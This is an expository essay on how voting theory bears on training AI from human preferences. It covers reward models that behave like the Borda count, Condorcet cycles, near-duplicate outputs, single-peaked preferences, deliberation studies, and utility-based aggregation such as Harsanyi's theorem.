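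Write r(y) for the score, or reward, of output y. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry assumption, by which the probability that a random person prefers y to z depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training looks for the rewards that make people's actual comparisons most likely. Suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons for a single prompt and can give every output any reward at all. Let p(y, z) be the share of people who really do prefer y to z. Training then minimises

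L(r) = −E[p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where E is the average over pairs of outputs drawn at random from the set under comparison. At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to L. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives, for every output y,

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E[p(y, z)],

where the average is now over z alone. The right-hand side is the chance that a random person prefers y to a random alternative. That is y's Borda score, apart from a change of scale, because an output earns one Borda point each time a voter ranks it above another. The left-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every output, and it rises as r(y) rises. An output therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments, long before anyone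 trained a language model.

If A, B and C in Condorcet's example are three replies to a prompt, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.20 for B, −0.04 for A and −0.16 for C. The reward model then predicts that 56 per cent of people prefer B to A, but 55 per cent actually prefer A to B. More data would not correct the error, because each reply's reward is a single number and no set of numbers can represent a cycle.

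The next stage of training can magnify small differences in reward. In the idealised case, the trained model produces each reply with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training weights reward. If the three replies start out equally likely, B's probability rises to about 40 per cent when β is 1 and about 90 per cent when β is 10, even though a majority of people would prefer A.

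Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like routine data cleaning. Every p(y, z) becomes 1 or 0, so an output's average is the share of the other outputs that it beats. The reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of two-way majority votes they win. In Condorcet's example each reply wins one, so B no longer wins overall. All three replies get the same reward, and training favours none of them.

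How developers collect the labels may also matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that this kind of training favours a Condorcet winner, where one exists, if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The result does not help with a cycle, which has no Condorcet winner.

Real training also departs from the ideal case in ways that affect which reply wins. Stanford's chapter warns that the match with the Borda count can fail if the comparisons over-represent some kinds of output, if different people label different pairs, or if preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the assumption is false, the best-fitting rewards depend on which outputs the developer samples. A cycle always violates the assumption. In Condorcet's example, if A and B are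 sampled equally often, B has the highest reward when C makes up more than 15 per cent of the sampled replies, and A has the highest when C makes up less. The preferences are the same in both cases, so the developer's sampling decides which reply the model learns to produce.

### Near-duplicate outputs

The sampling problem often involves "clones", options so similar that people rank them almost together. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52 per cent to 48. Then someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. The Chinese restaurant's supporters split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote.

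Clones are rare in elections but common in AI training, because a language model asked for several replies often gives the same answer in different words. Suppose the sample contains five versions of reply B from Condorcet's example, and people are evenly split between any two of them. With seven replies in all, A gets 190 Borda points, each version of B gets 189, and C gets 125. B loses its lead because each extra copy gives A another opponent that a majority ranks below A.

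*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) tested this with replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It trained one reward model on an original set of replies and another on the same set with near-duplicates added, and the topic with the highest reward differed between the two. This small synthetic case confirms that the problem can occur but does not show how often it affects commercial models.

The same paper proposes a repair. Each reply gets a weight equal to the share of all possible replies that lie closer to it than to any other reply in the sample. Near-duplicates split a region, so each counts for less. If the five versions of B shared the weight of one reply, B would regain its lead. In the researchers' test, the weighted method kept the rewards for the three topics about the same after they added the duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone must still decide how to measure the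 distance between replies. Two answers that differ by the word "not" have similar wording but very different meanings.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

A reward model can also fail to respect unanimous preferences. If it could set each output's reward independently, it would respect them, as the Borda count does. But a real reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it computes rewards from features of the outputs, and a change that improves one reward alters many others.

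In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score outputs by a weighted sum of their features. They proved that under a wide class of training objectives, including the standard one, the model can give one output a higher reward than another even when everyone prefers the other. These models can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when majority preferences are consistent and the model could express that ranking.

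Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give a simple example of how this happens with a single voter in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In this version with numbers, each output has two features, and the voter's score for it is half the first feature plus the second.

| Output | First feature | Second feature | Voter's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
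| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter ranks the outputs a, c, b. The reward model is trained on all three comparisons, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1, which limits their overall size. The best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that gives confident predictions for the two comparisons that involve a, where the outputs differ greatly. Ranking b and c correctly would improve the fit on that comparison by less than it would worsen the fit on the other two. The model therefore ranks b above c, although the only voter prefers c.

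Real reward models may have no such explicit limit, but disagreement among several voters has a similar effect. When people are split over a pair of outputs, a large difference in reward incurs a heavy penalty for every person who disagrees. These disputed comparisons keep the weights small, and the model can then fail to follow a unanimous preference between two very similar outputs.

Unanimity can still fail with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for models that use polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their proofs rely on carefully arranged examples, so they don't show that large reward models often overrule unanimous preferences, and unanimity is rare anyway when there are many evaluators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as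 helpfulness and harmlessness. A model could then score one reply above another that is both more helpful and less harmful.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. Ge and colleagues found that, with this kind of reward model, every rule that uses only the majority's choice for each pair violates unanimity in some cases. They then designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the output with the most majority wins among those the model can put there. The rule never contradicts a unanimous preference, and it reproduces the majority's ranking whenever there is one that the model can express. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gets similar guarantees from linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints, and also guarantees that a Condorcet winner always comes first. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the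 usual training method and change the data. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference between outputs evenly, and the differences are all the same size, unanimity holds for reward models that add up weighted features, though the model can still contradict consistent majorities.

None of these guarantees determines an outcome when majority preferences form a cycle. A rule that must reproduce the majority's ranking then has no ranking to reproduce, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* says that the requirement holds "vacuously". The repairs are valuable because they make reward models behave better when people broadly agree, but the objection concerns cases where they don't.

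### Choosing the rule in the open

The reply does refute the claim that a vote can leave an AI with no consistent ranking to act on. The Borda count produces a consistent ranking from every set of individual rankings, and so does ranked pairs once the group has a way to break ties. Both rules violate only one of Arrow's conditions, independence, and there is no very good argument for that condition.

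But the objection had a second part, that the ranking might come from the choice of rule and not from the members. Here the reply is weaker, because the rules disagree most in the cases that prompted the objection. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
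| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The majorities again form a cycle. Instant runoff elects A, ranked pairs elects B, and the Borda count elects C, one point ahead of B. Each of the three options wins under a rule that organisations use or that experts recommend.

Conitzer and colleagues accept that the choice of voting rule matters and argue that developers should therefore make it deliberately. The rule is now a by-product of the training method. They suggest adding a separate step in which several people rank the replies to each prompt, a stated voting rule combines their rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the result. Anyone could then see which rule the developer had used and object to it.

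They also think the reasons for choosing a rule should depend on its use. People running an internet poll should worry about voters using false names to vote twice, but a faculty that votes by show of hands needn't. Clones matter little in most elections but a great deal for chatbots, which is a strong reason not to use the Borda count with chatbots. Instant runoff handles clones well, but it can eliminate a Condorcet winner, as it eliminated delay in the earlier nine-person example. A group that cares about both clones and Condorcet winners has reason to choose ranked pairs, the Schulze rule or Split Cycle. All three elect B from the 23 ballots.

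This answer is better than it may first appear, because a group can have good reasons for choosing one rule over another and can settle on those reasons before anyone knows which option they will favour. Reasonable rules can therefore disagree without the choice between them being arbitrary, contrary to what Riker's examples suggest. If the members accept the reasons, a director who wanted A has lost under a procedure that they had grounds to endorse.

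But not every group will accept the same reasons. Someone who values broad acceptability may prefer the Borda count because it tends to favour compromises, while others complain that it rewards blandness. If the members disagree, they could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote too.

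## The reply that real disagreement is too orderly to cycle

If a group never produces the troublesome profiles, a voting rule can give up unrestricted domain and meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Theorists call this approach domain restriction. Arrow accepted it when whoever chooses the rule already knows something about the members' preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of selfish people dividing a pie. A rule for them need not cover anyone who wants a smaller slice.

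Supporters of this reply keep majority voting between pairs of options and argue that people's disagreements are usually orderly enough to produce consistent majorities.

### Options that lie on a line

Suppose five people decide how an AI assistant should handle medical questions. Its options, from least to most cautious, are to answer freely, answer with a warning, give only general information, or refuse.

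| Members | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | answer freely | warn | general information | refuse |
| 3 | warn | general information | answer freely | refuse |
| 4 and 5 | refuse | general information | warn | answer freely |

This profile is single-peaked, meaning that each member has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The members disagree about how cautious the assistant should be, but they all judge the options by how cautious each one is.

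The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if a profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, two-way majority votes produce a complete and transitive group ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. Here the five favourites, from least to most cautious, are answer freely, answer freely, warn, refuse and refuse, so warn, the median, ranks first.

The median wins against any more cautious option because members 1, 2 and 3 give it three of the five votes. Member 3 prefers to warn, and so do members 1 and 2, because the more cautious option lies beyond the warning from their positions. Members 3, 4 and 5 defeat the less cautious option in the same way. With n voters, the median voter and everyone on the side away from the rival option always make up at least (n + 1)/2 votes.

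The rest of the group's ranking is consistent too. Preferences over any three options from the line are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two and they can't form a cycle. The group ranks the warning first, then general information, then answering freely, then refusing, and every majority is 3 to 2. Only one member put the warning first, so plurality voting would have produced a tie between answering freely and refusing.

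With an even number of voters, ties can make majority preference intransitive even when the voters' rankings are single-peaked. In the Encyclopedia's example, one voter ranks three options C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. These rankings are single-peaked with C in the middle. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. The economist Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter, whose single-peaked ranking stays the same whatever the real voters want. A committee of four could use a ranking based on the AI's default setting as its fifth ballot.

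Using the median also discourages dishonest voting. Suppose each member names a favourite option and the assistant adopts the median. Member 4, who wants the assistant to refuse, gains nothing by lying, because naming a less cautious option either changes nothing or moves the result further from refusal. This does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies only to rules defined for every profile of preferences.

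Black's theorem does not answer Riker's complaint that reasonable rules can choose different winners. In the earlier example, where three rules gave nine people three different results, the rankings were single-peaked, with delay in the middle. *May's theorem in one dimension* partly answers the complaint by showing that, when rankings are single-peaked without ties and the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, respects unanimity and always gives a transitive result. But this can hold only among rules that decide each pair of options by how voters rank that pair, because the Borda count also has all four properties. Anyone who has given up the independence condition still has several rules to choose from.

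### Why the committee has no such line

The committee's three options seem to have a natural order: release, delay, cancel. Member 1 ranks them in that order. Member 2 prefers delay, then cancel, then release, which also fits the order. Member 3 prefers cancel, then release, then delay, and so ranks both ends of the order above the middle.

Rearranging the line does not help. If preferences fit a line of three options, no member ranks the middle one last, because a member whose favourite is at one end prefers the middle option to the one at the far end. Member 1 ranks cancel last, member 2 ranks release last, and member 3 ranks delay last, so no option can go in the middle.

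Member 3 could reasonably rank delay last, thinking that it would cost money and settle nothing. If member 3 instead ranked the options cancel, delay, release, the profile would be single-peaked and delay would beat each alternative by 2 to 1.

In 1966 Sen proposed a more general test, called value restriction. A set of three options passes if no member ranks a particular one of them first, or none ranks it second, or none ranks it third. If every set of three passes, the number of members is odd and no member's ranking has ties, majority voting gives a transitive result. Single-peaked profiles pass because the middle option is never last. A profile also passes if every member ranks cancelling either above all launches or below all of them, because cancelling is then never second.

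The test works because majorities can prefer release to delay, delay to cancel, and cancel to release only if each of the committee's three rankings has at least one supporter. Suppose that nobody holds member 1's ranking of release, delay, cancel. Each of the other five possible rankings puts at most one of these pairs in that order: release above delay, or delay above cancel. The supporters of those two preferences therefore add up to no more than the number of voters, so they cannot both be majorities. The same argument applies to the rankings of members 2 and 3.

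Each option appears once in every position across those three rankings. If an option never appears in one of the positions, one of the three rankings is missing and the cycle cannot form. The committee fails Sen's test because release, delay and cancel each come first for one member, second for another and third for the other.

### When a vote covers more than one issue

The options can plausibly be ordered along a single line if the members are choosing only a level of caution. But instructions to a general-purpose AI usually cover several issues at once, and people who agree on one issue may disagree on another.

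Suppose three people choose an assistant's caution and its initiative (how much it does without asking), each on a scale from 0 to 4. They vote on three packages: X has caution 0 and initiative 1, Y has caution 4 and initiative 1, and Z has caution 2 and initiative 4. Each person prefers the package closest to their ideal by straight-line distance.

| Member | Ideal caution | Ideal initiative | Distance to X | Distance to Y | Distance to Z |
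|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though every member's preferences are single-peaked on caution and on initiative taken separately.

The group could vote on one setting at a time. The median ideals are caution 1 and initiative 2, so the assistant would receive a definite instruction. But members 2 and 3 both prefer package Z to that combination. Separate votes avoid the cycle because the group never votes between Z and the result. Richard McKelvey's work on voting in several dimensions shows how far such cycles can extend.

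In a test on AI benchmarks, introducing a second dimension made single-peaked profiles much less common. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated performance measures as voters and language models as the options, using 83 sets of models and 57 exam subjects. With three measures of accuracy as the voters, 99.98 per cent of profiles were single-peaked. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure fell to 39.79 per cent.

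The first result is unsurprising, because the accuracy measures differ mainly in how strictly they compare a model's answer with the correct one. The second comes from measures of different things, which is closer to the case of a public that cares about both safety and usefulness. Even so, majorities were transitive in 80.84 per cent of those profiles. Majorities are often consistent even without single-peakedness, which guarantees consistency. It is uncertain how far these figures carry over to people, who have opinions and can be persuaded to compromise.

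### Limits on what the system can do

Another way to restore consistency is to restrict the group's possible decisions instead of its members' preferences. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) studied this approach for cases with too many people and issues to collect every opinion. A rule takes a random sample in which each entry records one person's ranking of the possible outcomes on one issue. It then produces a ranking for every issue, and the combination of these rankings must come from a limited set. For a language model, the set contains the combinations that the model can learn to follow.

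Qiu adapted Arrow's conditions to this setting. If two available combinations differ only in how they order two outcomes on one issue, and everyone prefers the same order, the rule must not choose the combination with the opposite order. The rule must also satisfy a form of independence, and as the sample grows it must settle on one order for any pair of outcomes on which the population is not evenly split. These requirements hold with a probability that approaches 1 for large samples. The rule treats people as interchangeable, so it cannot make anyone a dictator.

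If every combination is available and each issue has at least three outcomes, no rule meets these conditions. Qiu then asked how much freedom is enough to make such a rule impossible. The answer uses a graph with an arrow from outcome u to outcome v if, wherever v is above u, the system can always swap the two without changing anything else. The impossibility returns if the arrows on even one issue form a loop through three or more outcomes. This loop depends on the system's options, so it can exist even when the population's preferences contain no cycle.

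The system can put three outcomes of one issue in any order without changing the rest of its behaviour. This follows from Qiu's proof that arrows combine, meaning that if u can always move above v, and v above w, then u can always move above w. Every outcome on a loop can therefore move above every other.

Qiu's example is a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for each of three defendants. A allegedly stole $5,000 and B allegedly stole $50,000, so the jury thinks it unfair to punish A more harshly than B. Recommending a milder outcome for A never breaks this constraint, but recommending a harsher one might. The changes that are always allowed for A therefore run only toward leniency and can't form a cycle. But C faces an unrelated fraud charge, and the jury can rank C's outcomes in any order, which is enough on its own to bring back the impossibility.

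A general-purpose assistant is likely to have many issues like C's. Its developer could probably change how it ranks answering, warning and refusing on one topic without changing its answers on an unrelated one. Qiu suggests that habits learned in training, such as treating similar cases alike or preferring a default response, may limit that freedom.

The case without loops offers limited reassurance. For every pattern of arrows without a loop, Qiu constructs at least one set of combinations on which some rule meets all the conditions, but it is not known whether such a rule exists for every set with that pattern. The conditions are also easier to meet in this case, because independence applies only to pairs that the system can swap in both directions. And if a system avoids a cycle because it cannot adopt some rankings, its consistency comes partly from its design, not only from what people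 want.

### Whether discussion makes preferences more orderly

Discussion might lead people to arrange the options along the same line. In a discussion of energy policy, for example, they may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then disagree about how much to pay for clean air while still placing the three energy sources in the same order along that line. Researchers call this "meta-agreement", meaning agreement about what the disagreement concerns.

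*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues. In these polls, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and invite them to a weekend of small-group discussions and question-and-answer sessions with experts. Participants answer the same questions again at the end. The issues included electricity supply in Texas, Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and tax sharing in New Haven, Connecticut. Each poll had 132 to 343 participants, who ranked three to five options per issue.

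The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted any one line. If there are no ties, this share is always at least two-thirds with three options, one-third with four, and two-fifteenths with five.

The share rose by 10.1 percentage points on average. It rose by 13.4 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but fell by 0.6 points on the three prominent ones. The largest increase was on tax sharing in New Haven, from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent. The share fell from 82.8 to 77.6 per cent on Australia's head of state.

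Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues, so participants did not simply converge on the same answer. In one Texas poll, the share of those with a clear first choice who chose energy conservation fell from 72 to 35 per cent after the discussion. Over the same weekend, the share of participants whose rankings fitted one line rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

Learning seems to have mattered. Where the researchers had tested factual knowledge, the share rose by an average of 14.7 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5.2 points among the rest. On the prominent issues, it rose by 8.1 points among those who knew more and fell by 10.6 among the rest. These differences make it less likely that people merely copied the positions of politicians they liked, though knowledge is only a rough sign of how carefully someone has thought.

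An experiment in New Haven gives some evidence that the discussion itself caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In each half, most or all of the increase on tax sharing came while that half was discussing it.

The polls provide weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles. All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the weekend, if a winner may tie with other options, so the discussion could not have created one where none existed. An AI taking instructions from these groups would have had an answer with or without the discussion, but the answer would have differed on the eight issues where discussion changed the winner. List and colleagues make the more cautious claim that discussion protects groups against cycles that might otherwise arise. Their simulations support this claim, since profiles closer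 to single-peaked were more likely to have a Condorcet winner.

Riker anticipated this argument. He agreed that if discussion gave voters a common view of the political dimension, "a transitive outcome is guaranteed", but he expected this only on minor issues. List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being prominent. Many decisions about AI behaviour, such as how an assistant should handle a request from a distressed teenager, probably fit that description, and few people will have settled views on them before they discuss them.

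### Small committees and large publics

The reply is most convincing for a small committee with a narrow remit. Its members can often agree on a scale, discuss what each point on it means, and check whether everyone's ranking fits. The committee choosing a policy on medical questions could do this in an afternoon. But in a small group, a single member can create a cycle, as member 3 does in the software committee.

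In a large public, almost every possible ranking will have at least one supporter, so the profile will rarely be perfectly single-peaked. But a few unusual voters can produce a cycle only if the other votes are very close. Suppose 1,001 people vote on the software. Five hundred rank the options release, delay, cancel; another 500 rank them delay, cancel, release; and one person ranks them cancel, release, delay. The first 1,000 fit a line with delay in the middle, but the last person's vote creates a cycle. Release beats delay by 501 to 500, delay beats cancel by 1,000 to 1, and cancel beats release by 501 to 500. If two people moved from the first group to the second, delay would beat both alternatives.

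The range of questions put to voters is therefore a bigger problem than the number of voters. Three people choosing a complete set of principles may have no obvious median, even if a million people choosing one level of caution do. In a small example from the electricity polls, List and colleagues found that before the discussion, Texans' rankings of broad goals, such as low cost, reliability and a clean environment, were less orderly than their rankings of policies, though two of the three polls on goals offered more options, which lowers the measure of order. A public that writes a constitution for a chatbot is also choosing among goals, and many more of them.

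Breaking the constitution into separate questions would make it easier to arrange the possible answers to each along a line. But people could not then vote on how the answers fit together, and someone would have to decide where one question ends and the next begins.

### Who decides which preferences count

Critics may object that restricting the permitted preferences is a choice made for the group. If a designer tells member 3 that delay must lie between release and cancel, and rejects any ballot that ranks delay last, the cycle disappears only because member 3 is no longer allowed to express that opinion. Majority voting on the remaining ballots may be consistent, but it no longer serves the whole committee.

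The pie example relies on a prediction about what people will want, not on such a ban. The prediction may be well founded, but if it turns out to be wrong after the developer has built the rule into a system, the system will have no instructions for the profile it faces.

Ballots can also restrict the preferences people express, though less openly. A form with only the question "how cautious should the assistant be, from 0 to 10?" always yields a median answer, but people who would accept either extreme and dislike the middle can't express that preference. Briefing materials can have a similar effect if they present an issue as a trade-off between two values when some participants care about a third. Order that emerges from discussion is better than order imposed by a form's design, if participants can reject the suggested scale and propose their own.

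A group can also accept every ballot and look for order afterwards. Gordienko and colleagues recommend such a procedure for benchmarks. It first checks whether the rankings have a structure that guarantees consistent majorities, and if they don't, whether the majorities are consistent anyway. If they aren't, it looks for a Condorcet winner, and if there is none, for the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside it. Nobody has to give up a preference, and most groups would probably get an answer before the last stage. For the software committee, the last stage returns a shortlist of release, delay and cancel.

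## The reply that strength of preference can be counted

The software committee's rankings are perfectly balanced, so they give an AI no reason to favour any of the three options. But a ranking omits how much a person cares. Suppose each member scores the options from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

| | Release | Delay | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
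| Member 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The majorities still form a cycle, but delay has the highest total because member 1 likes it almost as much as release. Totals can never form a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

Scores like these are cardinal utilities, which record how strongly a person prefers each option, not just how they rank it. Gambles give the scores a definite meaning. Member 1's score of 0.8 for delay means that member 1 would be equally happy with a guaranteed delay or with an 80 per cent chance of release and a 20 per cent chance of cancellation.

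Arrow excluded utilities deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. He could accept that some preferences are stronger than others, but he thought nobody could say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh an opposite preference in someone else, so a voting rule could not make use of their strength. If he was wrong, the objection's second premise fails, because a group could have preferences that don't come from rankings alone.

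### Utilities without a common scale

Sen tested Arrow's view in 1970 by extending the framework from rankings to utilities. A rule now takes a list of utility functions, one Uᵢ for each member i, where Uᵢ(x) is that member's utility from option x, and returns a group ranking. Sen could then vary how much information the utilities were taken to carry, by requiring the rule to return the same ranking for any two lists that carry the same information.

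Gambles leave the zero and the unit of each person's scale open, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If nothing connects one person's unit to another's, the group ranking must stay the same when every Uᵢ(x) becomes

aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ(x), with bᵢ > 0,

where each member may have a different a and b.

Sen proved that under this requirement Arrow's impossibility returns, because we can tell only which of two numbers on a private scale is larger. If two lists of utilities give each member the same ranking of release and delay, we can choose a and b for each member so that the first list's numbers for release and delay, once rescaled, equal those in the second. The rescaling cannot change the group ranking. Independence, restated for utilities, requires the same result for a pair whenever everyone's numbers for that pair are the same. The two lists must therefore produce the same group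 ranking of release and delay. This means the group ranking of the pair depends only on how the members rank it, so Arrow's theorem applies.

Member 1 scores release at 1 and delay at 0.8. Only the score for cancel suggests that the member is nearly indifferent between them, because on a private scale the two scores could equally well be 1 and 0.

A rule can use the third option to fix the scale, as the committee did by scoring from 0 to 1, but it then violates independence. Suppose cancel drops out and each member rescales the two remaining options. Members 1 and 3 score release at 1 and delay at 0, and member 2 does the reverse. Release now wins by 2 to 1, although delay was ahead of it by 1.8 to 1.4.

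*Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) proves a related result for machine learning. Data sources, such as hospitals or mobile phones, take the place of voters, and the errors of candidate models on each source's data take the place of preferences. With three or more sources whose error scales are not comparable, the only learning method that meets conditions like Arrow's minimises the errors on a single source's data. Muandet attributes this to the lack of comparability. But his independence condition allows only rankings to be used, so it would exclude comparable numbers too. Hospitals that all count missed diagnoses per thousand patients could sensibly add up their error rates if they dropped that condition.

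### Who sets the scale

Utilities therefore help only if the group can compare them between people, and how it compares them can determine the winner. If member 3's preferences are three times as strong as the 0-to-1 scale implies, their scores become 1.2 for release, 0 for delay and 3 for cancel. The totals are then 2.2, 1.8 and 3.3, and cancel wins.

The members' gambles don't show whether to triple member 3's scores. Giving everyone the same range isn't neutral, because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is false if member 3 would lose a job and the others would lose an afternoon. Giving everyone the same total number of points isn't neutral either. It keeps delay in first place but moves cancel ahead of release.

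The comparison need not be exact, though. With the other scales fixed, delay stays first until member 3's scale is one and a half times as large as the others'. Member 1's scale would have to be three times as large before release won. An AI could report these limits along with its choice, and the committee could argue about whether member 3's stake exceeds the limit for that member.

Some cases are much less sensitive to how each person's preferences are scaled. In Cederborg's example, 51 per cent of people would find it mildly nice if a powerful AI hurt everyone else as much as possible. If each person in the majority gains 0.01 and each person in the minority loses 1, then among 100 people the gains add up to 0.51 and the losses to 49. The majority's scale would have to be almost 100 times as large to reverse the result. Counting strength of preference therefore avoids a terrible outcome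 that majority voting would produce, but it doesn't guarantee protection for minorities, because 5,000 people with the same small gain would outweigh the 49 victims.

### The reward for exaggeration

The scores also have to come from members who know how the AI will use them. If member 1 gives delay a 0 instead of 0.8, delay's total falls to 1.0 and release wins with 1.4. Any score below 0.4 has the same effect, so member 1 can keep the true ranking and lie only about strength. Members can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows, but scores also let them gain by misreporting strength alone.

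The others can respond. Member 3 prefers cancel to release and so lowers release from 0.4 to 0, which makes cancel win with 1.3. Member 2 then lowers cancel from 0.3 to 0. Each member now gives 1 to a favourite and 0 to everything else, and all three options have a total of 1. The scores no longer show strength of preference, which was supposed to settle the cycle. If the AI breaks the tie at random, member 1's expected utility is (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or 0.6, compared with 0.8 from the delay that honest scores would have produced.

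### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding utilities in 1955. Instead of proposing a rule and defending it, he started from assumptions about how people and groups should rank gambles:

- Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group also ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
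- The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group, and if every member prefers one to the other, the group does too.

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not affect the ranking.

The proof depends on mixing gambles. By unanimity, two gambles that give every member the same utility have the same value for the group, so W depends only on the members' utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each member's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two gambles, and so is the group's. Any other mixture also averages the utilities, weighted by the probabilities, and only a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant has this property.

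Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Arrow's. Harsanyi considered only one set of members' utilities and assumed that the group already had a consistent ranking, whereas Arrow wanted a rule that would produce a ranking from every profile. For the same reason, Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In the committee's case, delay wins if the members have equal weights. Cancel wins if member 3 is counted three times, and release wins if member 1 is counted four times, by 4.4 to delay's 4.2. All three choices are compatible with Harsanyi's assumptions, so the committee still needs a separate reason to weight its members equally.

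The assumption about the group can also be disputed. It implies that if two people have an equal claim to an indivisible prize and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it, the group must also be indifferent between giving it to the first and tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. Another worry is that utilities derived from gambles partly measure attitudes to risk. A cautious member gives a middling option a higher score than a risk-taker would, even if both care about it equally.

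### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result also requires the members to agree about probabilities. Suppose two directors share an AI system that can work on only one of their projects next month. Each values their own project at 1 and the other's at 0. The first is 80 per cent sure that sales will rise this month, and the second is 80 per cent sure that they will fall. Somebody suggests that the system work on the first director's project if sales rise and on the second's if they fall.

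Each director estimates their own chance of winning at 80 per cent, so both prefer this plan to a coin toss. But no weighted sum with fixed weights gives the system a reason to adopt it. If the first director has more weight, the system should work on the first project whatever happens to sales. If the weights are equal, the plan is no better than the coin toss.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, worked out what an AI should do instead. They considered efficient plans, where no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. In such a plan, each person's weight changes as the system observes the world. The weight equals a starting weight multiplied by the probability, under that person's beliefs, of everything observed so far.

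If the two directors start with equal weights and sales rise, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so the system works on the first director's project. If the directors make the same predictions for a second month and sales rise again, the weights become 0.64 and 0.04, and the first director's weight is 16 times the second's. Both would have accepted this at the start because each expected to gain from it.

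This result is hard to assess. It gives the AI a consistent policy that the directors would not unanimously reject in advance. But the second director loses influence over the system's purpose because of a mistake about sales, and may reasonably object that a poor forecaster's interests matter as much as anyone's. The initial agreement is also suspect, since it existed only because at least one director was overconfident. A group could decide not to be bound by this kind of unanimity, and instead pool its members' forecasts first and keep the weights fixed.

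### Grades instead of numbers

A group that distrusts numerical utilities might ask for grades. Suppose the committee uses five, from "excellent" through "good", "acceptable" and "poor" to "terrible":

| | Release | Delay | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | excellent | good | terrible |
| Member 2 | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Member 3 | acceptable | terrible | excellent |
| Median | acceptable | good | poor |

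Ranking the options by their median grades puts delay first, then release, then cancel. With an odd number of members, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The rule accepts any grades and always gives a ranking. If everyone grades one option above another, the first has the higher median. No member is a dictator, and the comparison of two options depends only on their own grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not covered ballots on which voters call options good or bad.

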